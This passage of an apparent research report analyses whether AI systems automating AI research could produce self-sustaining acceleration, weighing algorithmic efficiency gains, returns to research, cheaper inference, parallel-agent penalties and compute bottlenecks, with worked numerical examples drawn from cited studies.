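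An agent therefore gives research a one-time gain without changing the pace afterwards. A better agent gets further and adds another gain. If companies release new models often enough, these gains can together look like steady acceleration.

If a company uses an efficiency gain to run the same agent more cheaply, or to run more copies of it, this helps little once the agent has picked all the apples it can reach. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that the feedback through inference is weak at present. Only a more capable model, which corresponds to a taller agent, raises λ.

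Cunningham and Shetty also ask when this growth would sustain itself. It would if each 1% of the apples harvested extended the next model's reach by more than 1%. For example, if a new model can reach another 4% of the apples and each 1% extends reach by 1.2%, the next model will reach a further 4.8%, and its successor 5.8%. If each 1% adds only 0.8%, the gains shrink to 3.2% and then 2.6%. The outcome depends partly on how many apples hang just above the agent's current reach, which nobody knows. They suspect that pre-training has few low apples, because it is expensive to check whether a change works at full scale. Prompts and the software around a model probably have more.

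The model leaves out some ways agents and people help each other. A human discovery can open up new easy improvements. For example, a new optimiser has settings that an agent can tune. Researchers who use AI may also do better than people or agents alone, which METR did not measure. The speedrun results therefore probably understate what AI contributes to a real laboratory, but they are good evidence that running today's agents for longer does not replace better ideas.

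### Gains that need larger training runs

An algorithmic improvement can increase efficiency much more in a large training run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), when they tried to explain Ho and colleagues' estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested gave less than a tenfold gain.

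Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with an older type called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. If this trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training about 352 times more efficient. A better balance between model size and data multiplied that gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes explain 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

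The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. But the gap widened within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a single number cannot describe how much an algorithm saves.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple rule:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

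Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms help only while *A* is below *T*. When both are 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. If the company later raises *T* to 1,000, capability is 1,000,000 with the better algorithms, compared with 10,000 with the old ones.

The rule also means that measured algorithmic efficiency can rise when a company only buys more chips. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency by dividing capability by training compute. In the example, that ratio is 10 when *T* is 10 and 1,000 when *T* is 1,000, so an observer would wrongly conclude that algorithms had become 100 times better.

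All three uses of an efficiency gain look less attractive in such a world. A company that cannot expand its training runs gets a smaller improvement in its next model and a smaller reduction in the cost of running it. The cost of its experiments also falls by a smaller factor than the cost of its final run, because the experiments are smaller. For instance, Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's saving at about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets, but only about 8-fold in their own small runs.

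Small experiments may also fail to reveal the best ideas. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research which found that the improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and confirm. An agent like Karpathy's, which judges every change after five minutes of training, would discard an idea that helps only in a run a million times larger.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence makes self-sustaining acceleration less likely, but expects the effect to be small. He argues that the size of the effect depends on how long a company waits before it measures a gain. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new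 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. The company can remove the effect of the larger run by testing the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale. At that scale, they perform as well as the old algorithms would with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a 2.5-fold gain.

On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about a quarter of the gain. It would remove much more from a comparison like Gundlach and colleagues', which spans a decade in which training runs grew many thousand-fold. Davidson thinks AI companies compare their models every few months, which would keep the bias small, but he is guessing about their methods and asks them to publish the data.

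There are two other reasons to doubt that scale will hold back the feedback as much as the history suggests. First, companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would have an incentive to find methods that make better use of small runs. Second, Kaplan's statement suggests that recent Claude models improved mostly through better algorithms, which the extreme rule would allow only if training compute had also grown. Epoch AI attributes such gains to better data, which can help at any scale, although its benefits could also grow with the size of the run.

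### What does a doubling of research buy?

Whether efficiency gains can sustain themselves depends on how quickly new ones get harder to find. Researchers measure this by the returns to software research, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about 1.2 doublings for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

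Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. With returns of 1.2, doubling the total research done so far makes the workforce 2.3 times larger. Doubling the total again requires twice as much work, so it takes 13% less time. With returns of 0.4, the workforce grows only 1.3-fold and the next doubling takes about 50% longer. With returns of 3.6, it takes less than a fifth of the time. Davidson and Houlden's range therefore includes both a rapid acceleration and one that soon fades.

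A simple way to estimate the returns is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which gives returns of exactly 1. If efficiency instead grows tenfold each year, as Ho guesses, and inputs still triple, the returns are 2.1. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, one more ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15% to sustain acceleration when the returns are 1, but by only about 7% when they are 2.1. Inputs have probably also grown faster than threefold a year, because companies now run many more AI workers, and this would lower the returns again.

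The figures for research inputs are at least as weak as those for efficiency. One common measure, the number of papers on language processing, leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in transformers, which researchers first developed for recognising images. Another measure combines an AI company's staff and computing power but leaves out the academic research the company draws on.

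Leaving out slow-growing inputs makes the returns look too low. Suppose efficiency and a company's own inputs both triple each year, which suggests returns of 1. If half of the relevant research happens outside the company and grows by only 50% a year, total inputs grow by a factor of about 2.1 and the returns are about 1.5. Nobody knows the right proportions, so the correction could be much larger or smaller.

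On the output side, researchers usually have only an average rate of progress over several years, and they have to assume it was constant. If reasoning models caused a burst of progress, it doesn't show in the average, and nobody can tell whether it came from more research or from one lucky idea. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. It may not hold for a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months, when some experiments still have to finish before others can start.

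METR's study of the speedrun provides a cleaner measurement on a much smaller problem. As contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half, the human labour needed for each further 1% reduction hardly changed. They gained skill and better tools, but good ideas became rarer, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. If that pattern held everywhere, progress would not get harder, and the returns would be far above Davidson and Houlden's range. METR doubts that the pattern would last over a wider range of improvements.

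Even an accurate estimate of the returns would cover only part of the feedback. Cunningham and Shetty class Davidson and Houlden's model with those in which AI already matches human researchers and further efficiency gains only add more AI researchers, so it describes what happens when a company uses its savings to run more of them. The feedback could be stronger than returns of 1.2 suggest if the same savings also produced models with better research taste, and it will be weaker if the extra AI researchers mostly search where others have already looked.

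## What do cheaper inference and better infrastructure code add?

Cheaper inference lets a company run more AI researchers on the same budget, and better infrastructure code gets more work out of the same chips. Both directly increase the amount or speed of research. They can also improve research decisions indirectly, because agents that think for longer may choose better experiments, and because the company can spend the savings on training a better model.

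### How fast is inference getting cheaper?

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, using any model and any amount of reasoning. Other recent estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per token, adjusted for the capability of the models on sale, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last seven months of that period.

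Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between the price of a token and the price of a result. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost roughly three times as much each, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but he had too little data to tell whether it rose or fell.

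A company that wants research done should care more about the price of a result. Benchmarks may exaggerate how fast that price falls, because the cheapest models are often distilled from larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem more brittle on other tasks. A model that matches last year's best score at a tenth of the cost may be worse at research than the model that set it.

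AI companies also run their own models at cost, whereas public prices include a profit margin that competition can reduce. To get closer to the underlying cost, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a margin. After they removed the effect of cheaper chips, the remaining fall in price was about threefold a year. They attribute this to better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes distillation and better training data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 4.5-fold a year in a company's own cost of a fixed capability.

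The best models have meanwhile become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. So a company that always gives its researchers the newest model may see its bill rise. It saves money only on work that an older or smaller model can do.

### How many copies is a better model worth?

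With the money it saves, a company can run more copies of a model, let each copy reason for longer or pay for more attempts at each problem. Cunningham and colleagues combine the number of copies and their quality in one formula:

effective AI labour = copies × capability^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how much capability counts relative to the number of copies. Capability here is again the exponential of the ECI. Older research on how far extra training compute can replace inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, one more ECI point multiplies effective labour by *e*^0.15 to *e*^0.3, or 1.16 to 1.35, so 100 copies of a model that scores one point higher do as much as 116 to 135 copies of the old one.

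The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, according to Epoch AI. By the formula, a year of progress is worth having 8 to 67 times as many copies. Running last year's model 4.5 times more cheaply gives only 4.5 times as many. If the new model costs no more to run, it is the better choice even at the low end of the range. If it costs five times as much, it is worth only 1.6 to 13 times as many copies for the same money, and the old model may be the better choice.

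The formula also helps a company decide how to use a gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the earlier example, a tenfold gain produced either a model about 15 ECI points better or a smaller model that matched the old one and cost about a third as much to run. The smaller model lets the company run about three times as many copies for the same money, but a 15-point improvement is equivalent to running 9 to 90 times as many, so the company gets far more AI labour from the better model.

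These ranges are wide because γ is an exponent and the evidence for it is weak. Cunningham and colleagues calculated it by dividing estimates from two studies that used different tasks and different model generations, and they say it needs updating. The formula also assumes that enough copies of a model can make up for any gap in capability. With a γ of 0.15, about 1,800 copies of a model would replace one copy of a model 50 points better. That may be roughly right for sorting documents, but if the weaker model can't write a working training program, 1,800 copies of it probably can't either. The formula is more believable for small differences in capability.

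### The penalty for parallel work

A hundred researchers rarely achieve a hundred times as much as one. Some of them try the same thing, and others wait for results they need before they can continue. Economists often represent this by making the output of research proportional to

*L*^λ

where *L* is the amount of labour and λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.5, output grows as the square root of the number of workers. A hundred copies then do the work of ten, and doubling the number of copies raises output by only 41%.

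The square root is an illustration, and the true value could be higher or lower for AI. Agents can share a finding with every other agent at once, which should reduce duplication. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, which increases it.

The penalty matters because the number of agents is growing fast. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. On the generous assumption that a day of agent work achieved as much as a day of human work, this would multiply the research workforce by 4.1, but with a square-root penalty output would only double. Agents also spend most of their effort on the parts of research that are easiest to delegate, and OpenAI found that high-level planning accounted for a minimal fraction of the tokens they produced.

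Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A company whose agent workforce grew at the same rate would have 4.6 times as many copies of a given model. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, the company would get about 2.1 times as much output.

In the AI Futures Model, the penalty doesn't apply to better research taste. The taste of the best researcher in a thousand would raise research effort 3.7-fold, and under a square-root penalty a company would need about 14 times as many workers to match that. If the penalty is applied to effective AI labour as a whole, it also reduces the gains from capability, because the formula converts capability into extra copies. Fourteen ECI points would then raise output between 2.9- and 8.2-fold instead of between 8- and 67-fold.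 Exempting taste from the penalty seems more sensible, since picking better experiments doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

One agent that works ten times as fast also avoids the repeated work that ten parallel agents might do, and it can use each result before taking the next step. But the extra speed helps much only when the agent's own work takes up most of the time. If an agent plans for one hour and the experiment runs for five, making the agent ten times faster shortens the cycle only from 6 hours to 5.1.

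### When can more attempts replace better judgement?

As with training data, extra attempts help only if something can pick out the good ones. A program can do this for kernels by timing every version that gives the right answers. But a company choosing a research direction may not be able to tell which of a hundred proposals is best until long after it has chosen one.

Even on tasks with clear answers, a better model can raise scores much more than a few extra agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results for "ultra", a setting in which four agents work in parallel. On SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws in complex software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71.2% alone and 74.3% with four agents. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 45.8% alone. Changing the model therefore added about 25 points, while adding three agents added about 3. The agents divide up the work as well as making separate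 attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of extra attempts.

Cheaper models can sometimes match expensive ones on research tasks with automatic scores. GPT-5.6 Terra costs half as much per token as Sol. On OpenAI's tests, Terra was about level with Sol at debugging research systems and at post-training other models. It did better on a NanoGPT task, though chance may have affected either model's result there. For such work, a company might reasonably choose Terra and run twice as many agents. But Sol was clearly better at writing kernels, scoring 61.1% to Terra's 49.2%.

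Most research decisions fall between having a perfect check and having none, because people and models can judge ideas a little better than chance. The value of extra ideas depends on how good the judge is. In the table, the true value of ideas follows a bell curve, and the judge picks the most promising idea from a batch. The table shows how many standard deviations above average the chosen idea is, for a perfect judge and for one whose ratings correlate at 0.3 with the true value.

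| Ideas to choose from | Perfect judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

A weak judge with 100 ideas does worse than a perfect judge with three. Giving the weak judge 1,000 ideas instead of 100 raises the result from 0.75 to 0.97. Improving the weak judge's correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps slightly more, raising the result to 1.00 with the same 100 ideas. If the correlation is zero, the choice is random and more ideas don't improve the result.

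Cheaper inference doesn't lower the cost of running experiments, which are usually the most reliable way to test ideas in AI research. If an agent spends $2 on its own reasoning and $8 on chips to test each idea, making inference ten times cheaper cuts the cost of an attempt from $10 to $8.20, so the same budget pays for 22% more attempts. If the agent instead spends $8 on reasoning and $2 on chips, the cost falls to $2.80, and the budget pays for 3.6 times as many attempts. Cheap inference therefore helps most with ideas that take a lot of thought and little testing.

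### A hundredfold increase in six months

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Agents' token use across the company grew about 22-fold over the same period.

OpenAI did not publish the share of its research compute that agents used at the start, so the hundredfold rise could have ended at a small share or a very large one. The starting share must have been 1% or less, because a share can't exceed 100%. If it was 0.05%, it rose to 5%, and if it was 0.5%, it rose to 50%, though it could not grow 100-fold again from either level.

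OpenAI says that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. They do show what the company was willing to give up, because chips running coding agents cannot be used for experiments at the same time. OpenAI presumably expected the agents to be more useful than the experiments they displaced. It could be wrong, especially if staff can start agents without considering other uses for the chips.

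The share spent on inference also affects whether the feedback can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, the elasticity of research effort to capability is γ multiplied by inference's share of research spending, which includes salaries and experiments. If inference takes 10% of the budget, one more ECI point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. In their calibration, self-sustaining acceleration requires a 15% increase per point. Inference would then have to take half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required share falls to between about a quarter and a half.

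Cheaper inference could move that share in either direction. If agents can replace other inputs, the company will buy so many more agents that their share of spending rises. If agents are of little use without more experiments, the company will run the agents it needs for less money and spend the savings on chips for experiments. The share then falls, and a more capable model does less to raise research effort. The hundredfold rise fits the first case better, but models also improved during those six months, which made more tasks worth handing over to agents.

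### Models that improve their own software

Models contribute most clearly to their own operation through infrastructure code. OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The work OpenAI staff described around that time sounds more modest. It included using Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor training runs, analyse data from them and clean up datasets.

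Better infrastructure code prevents some experiments from failing. If bugs spoil 20 of every 100 runs and an agent prevents half of these failures, the number of useful runs rises from 80 to 90, a 12.5% increase. It also prevents some false conclusions, since a bug in the training code can make a good idea look bad. Researchers learn more from the same chips, although they are no better at choosing what to try. OpenAI reports some indirect evidence of this. In 2026, attendance fell at the office hours that several of its teams held for researchers who were having trouble with experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

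By July, models were also changing the software that runs them. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its models. This and the model's other kernel improvements cut the cost of serving by 20%. The work was suitable for an agent because OpenAI had trained the model to write in two languages designed for kernels and had invested in tools to check that the new kernels computed the right results.

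Sol also improved a technique called speculative decoding. A large model normally produces one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. With speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. Each correct prediction saves a slow step. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its own draft model, supervised the training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. The new draft model increased the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%.

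A 20% cut in serving costs lets a company run 25% more copies for the same money. By the formula for effective labour, this is worth between 0.7 and 1.5 ECI points, which the best models have recently gained in three to six weeks. The kernels are a real saving for a company that serves a billion users, but they add little to its research workforce. OpenAI also doesn't say how much its engineers would have saved in the same time without the model, so only part of the saving may count as feedback.

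### Why large gains in one part stay small overall

Speeding up one piece of code shortens only the time spent in that piece. If it takes up a fraction *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the new total is

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of the old one. A 52-fold speedup, like the one Claude Mythos Preview achieved on Anthropic's test, would make a job about 24% faster if the improved code took up a fifth of its time. Making that code infinitely fast would bring the gain to only 25%. For the same reason, the eightfold rise since 2024 in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day can't by itself multiply research output by eight.

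Some components also have little room for improvement themselves, such as the kernel that can at most double in speed. If a training run spent all its time in such a kernel, doubling the kernel's speed would let the company train with twice as much computation in the same time. At 6.5 ECI points for each *e*-fold increase in training compute, this would add about 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. The company could make this gain only once for a given type of chip.

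The same limits explain why the feedback could come in growth spurts. In the earlier example from Cunningham and colleagues, the costs of two necessary parts of training add up, so that

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

where *A* is overall efficiency and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. If both parts start at 1, improving the second by 1% raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. After a tenfold gain in *A*₂, which raises *A* only about 1.8 times, another 1% adds just 0.09%, because the second part now accounts for only one eleventh of the remaining cost.

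If AI can improve only the second part, overall progress speeds up as long as

*a* + *b* × *c* × *s* − (1 − *s*) > 1

where *s* is now the second part's share of the remaining computation. The other letters have the same meaning as before, except that *a* and *b* describe discoveries about the second part alone. Two things have changed from the earlier condition. Only a fraction *s* of each improvement reaches overall efficiency, which weakens the loop through capability. The share itself also shrinks by (1 − *s*) per cent for each 1% improvement, which directly slows overall progress.

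In an invented example, *a* is 0.2, *b* × *c* is 1.25, and AI improves a part that uses 95% of the computation. These values produce a spurt that begins and then ends.

| Units used by the part AI can improve | Units used by the other part | Overall efficiency | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.89 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 16 | 0.21 |

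The growth rate rises by 37% while overall efficiency quadruples, peaks when the improvable part accounts for 80% of the remaining computation, and then falls. Efficiency can never rise more than 20-fold, because the other part still uses 5 units. A company that measured its progress during the first two doublings would see self-sustaining acceleration, and its efficiency figures would not show that the acceleration was about to end. It could predict this only by measuring how much computation each part still used.

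As in the apple-picking model, another spurt requires a more capable AI model, in this case one that has learned to improve the other part. More copies of the old model would not change those 5 units.

### Can savings produce a better researcher?

Better infrastructure code gives a team no advantage in the fixed-experiments test, which holds the number and speed of experiments equal.

Cheaper inference can give a team an advantage because the test doesn't limit how much the team thinks. A team with ten times as much AI labour could generate 1,000 ideas instead of 100 and run experiments on the best 100. Even if it judged ideas poorly, its experiments should be better on average. It could also have its agents reason for longer about each result. The team would learn more from the same number of experiments, though whether the model has become a better researcher is partly a matter of definition.

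How much more is uncertain, because the best evidence on longer reasoning concerns problems with known answers. Toby Ord, whose argument Epoch AI discusses, compared two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. The model's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from around 33% to around 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that these figures are a few points read off charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Mathematics problems also contain everything needed to solve them, whereas an agent choosing an experiment may lack facts that only another experiment can supply.

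Both channels can improve the researcher more directly if the company uses what it saves to train a better model. A company might use 60 of its 100 units of computing power to serve customers, 36 for experiments and 4 for the final training run. Cutting the computing power needed to serve customers by 20% frees 12 units. If the company divides these between experiments and final training in the old proportions, both grow by 30%, and the next model gains about 1.7 ECI points. If it puts all 12 units into the final run, that run becomes four times as large and the model gains about 9 points. The second choice is riskier because the company would have no additional experiments to prepare for a much larger run.

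OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so it may instead use the chips freed by better kernels to serve more customers. Research would then benefit only later, if the extra revenue pays for more chips.

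## Does the supply of computing power cap the feedback?

Every experiment in AI research takes both labour and chips. Suppose a team has 1,000 chips, and each trial run needs 100 of them for a day. If slow coding leaves half the chips idle, the team completes five runs a day, and agents that write code faster can raise that to ten. Once all the chips are in use, more agents won't help unless they make the runs smaller or choose better ones.

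### How much computing power goes to experiments?

About 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. Epoch AI based this estimate on press reports, which put OpenAI's spending on computing power at $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research in 2024 and $5 billion in total. It then estimated what the final runs cost. GPT-4.5 probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. At those rates it would have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total even at the high end. The $5 billion is less certain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over.

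Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's larger share for final runs seems to fit that expectation, but it could be as low as 12% if the company's video models are excluded. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025. Research used about half of the total that year, a smaller share than in 2024, but the computing power used for research must still have at least roughly doubled.

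A large budget for experiments doesn't prove that experiments limit progress. OpenAI may buy so much computing power because chips are easier to get than good researchers. The feedback depends on how much more research a company could do if AI gave it far more labour while the number of chips stayed the same.

### How a ceiling arises

Economists usually combine two inputs with a formula that has one number for how well each can replace the other. For experiment throughput, it is

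throughput = (α*E*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *E* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and α is the weight of experiment compute. If ρ (rho) is 1, labour and chips can replace each other completely. If ρ is below 0, they are complements.

When ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the first term is left, and throughput is α^(1/ρ) × *E*. With α = 0.5, *E* = 1 and ρ = −1, this equals 0.5^(−1), or 2, so adding labour could at most double the number of useful experiments. The table shows throughput for other values, with both inputs starting at 1 and experiment compute held constant.

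| Labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 22 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 87 | no ceiling |

The median estimate in the AI Futures Model is −0.155, which gives a ceiling of about 87. The value −0.4 corresponds to an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI has used to argue that a software-only acceleration would be short-lived. Much of the dispute is about which column best describes AI research.

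A company could see AI speed up its research for years and still not know which ceiling it was approaching. With ten times as much labour, the columns for −0.4 and −0.155 differ by only about a fifth, though one ceiling is 15 times the other.

Throughput also becomes less responsive to labour well before it reaches the ceiling. At the start, 1% more labour raises throughput by 0.5%. After labour has grown a hundredfold, 1% more raises it by 0.33% if ρ is −0.155 and by only 0.14% if ρ is −0.4. The part of the elasticity *b* that comes from running more experiments therefore shrinks as AI labour grows, and an acceleration that relies on it can be temporary.

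The ceiling also depends heavily on the weight α, which gets less attention than ρ. In a company that divides its budget efficiently, α is roughly the share of research spending that goes to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If experiment compute accounts for the other two thirds, the ceiling falls from 87 to 14 at ρ = −0.155, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4.

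A limited supply of chips can prevent self-sustaining acceleration even if it sets no ceiling. If ρ is 0 and α is two thirds, doubling labour raises throughput by only 26%. If doubling both inputs would double algorithmic efficiency twice, doubling labour alone would bring only two thirds of a doubling, which is too little for the feedback to sustain itself.

### What company budgets reveal

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses AI companies' purchases to try to estimate how well chips and labour substitute for each other. When chips get cheaper relative to wages, companies buy more of them per employee. If chips substitute well for people, companies buy enough more that chips' share of the budget rises. The share falls if the two are complements, because extra chips are of little use without extra staff.

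Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage rise in chips per employee when chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages. It equals 1/(1 − ρ), so chips and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1.

The first version counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 and no ceiling. The second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, so it counts how many experiments near that size a company could afford. It gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

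The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company buys 100 times as much computing power per employee. Its spending on chips per employee rises tenfold, which makes chips look like a good substitute for people, with a σ of 2. But suppose the company's largest training run also grew 100-fold. An experiment of the new size costs ten times as much as one of the old size did, and the company can afford the same number per employee as before. Because the number of experiments per employee didn't fall when their price rose, people and experiments don't appear to substitute for each other at all, and σ is 0.

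The second version also has a serious weakness in its data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for the split between research and training compute, a reported ratio of 1 to 3 at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. Using a constant ratio fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, so the data can't show whether companies ran more or fewer of them over time. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

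The first version uses better data, but there is reason to doubt it too. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw computing power is the right measure. Both versions also cover a period when people did nearly all the research, so they provide little evidence about what much smarter workers could do with the same chips.

The choice between them matters in Whitfill and Wu's model. If labour and chips are complements, growth in algorithmic efficiency can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips only if the direct elasticity *a* is above 1. Past discoveries would then have to make new ones so much easier that a fixed human staff could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But their condition concerns the long run, and a ceiling of 87 leaves room for a great deal to happen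 before then.

### Can smaller experiments get around the limit?

Algorithmic efficiency reduces the compute needed for both experiments and final training runs. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson argue that this could let progress keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. Experiment throughput would then grow along with AI labour, contrary to the assumption behind the ceiling.

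This workaround fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version. A company will also use a more efficient method to train a more capable model on the same chips. An experiment that uses 1% of the computing power of the largest run still takes 1% of the chips, so the company can't run more of these experiments than before. The workaround succeeds only if researchers can still learn what they need to know about next year's models from experiments at last year's capability.

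Davidson expects that smaller experiments will often be enough. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he points out that the largest training runs grew much faster over the past ten years than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

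Josephson accepts the history but thinks it shows less than Davidson supposes. The experiments that leading companies call "small" now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, far more computing power than a few years ago. Runs of this size are probably large enough to reveal which ideas will work at the frontier. If so, the past decade never tested the case in dispute, because experiments kept growing in absolute terms even as they shrank relative to the largest runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would stop growing.

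Some ideas show little benefit in small tests. One of Josephson's examples is multi-query attention, a change to the transformer that saves memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a problem, but it later became important in much larger ones. On a model with 165 million parameters, Josephson and his team also tested three improvements that help at any scale. Together, these cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5. He estimates the benefit of the transformer itself at 10- to 50-fold at large scale.

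His evidence covers only pre-training, and compute may limit progress much less elsewhere. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements to fine-tuning, prompting or the software around a model often helped as much in a particular area as a more than fivefold increase in training compute. Testing a prompt or a piece of software doesn't require training a new model. Davidson argues that AI researchers would turn to whichever route needed the fewest chips, so compute would have to limit every route to stop the feedback. But AI researchers that avoided all compute-heavy experiments would miss any discovery that requires one. If ideas like the transformer account for most progress, as Josephson believes, the routes that need little compute may run out early.

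Davidson gives other reasons to expect a ρ close to zero. Economists' estimates come mostly from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while AI could increase research labour many thousand-fold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. He thinks a workforce of fast AI researchers could reorganise itself in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since finding the best way to do research also takes experiments.

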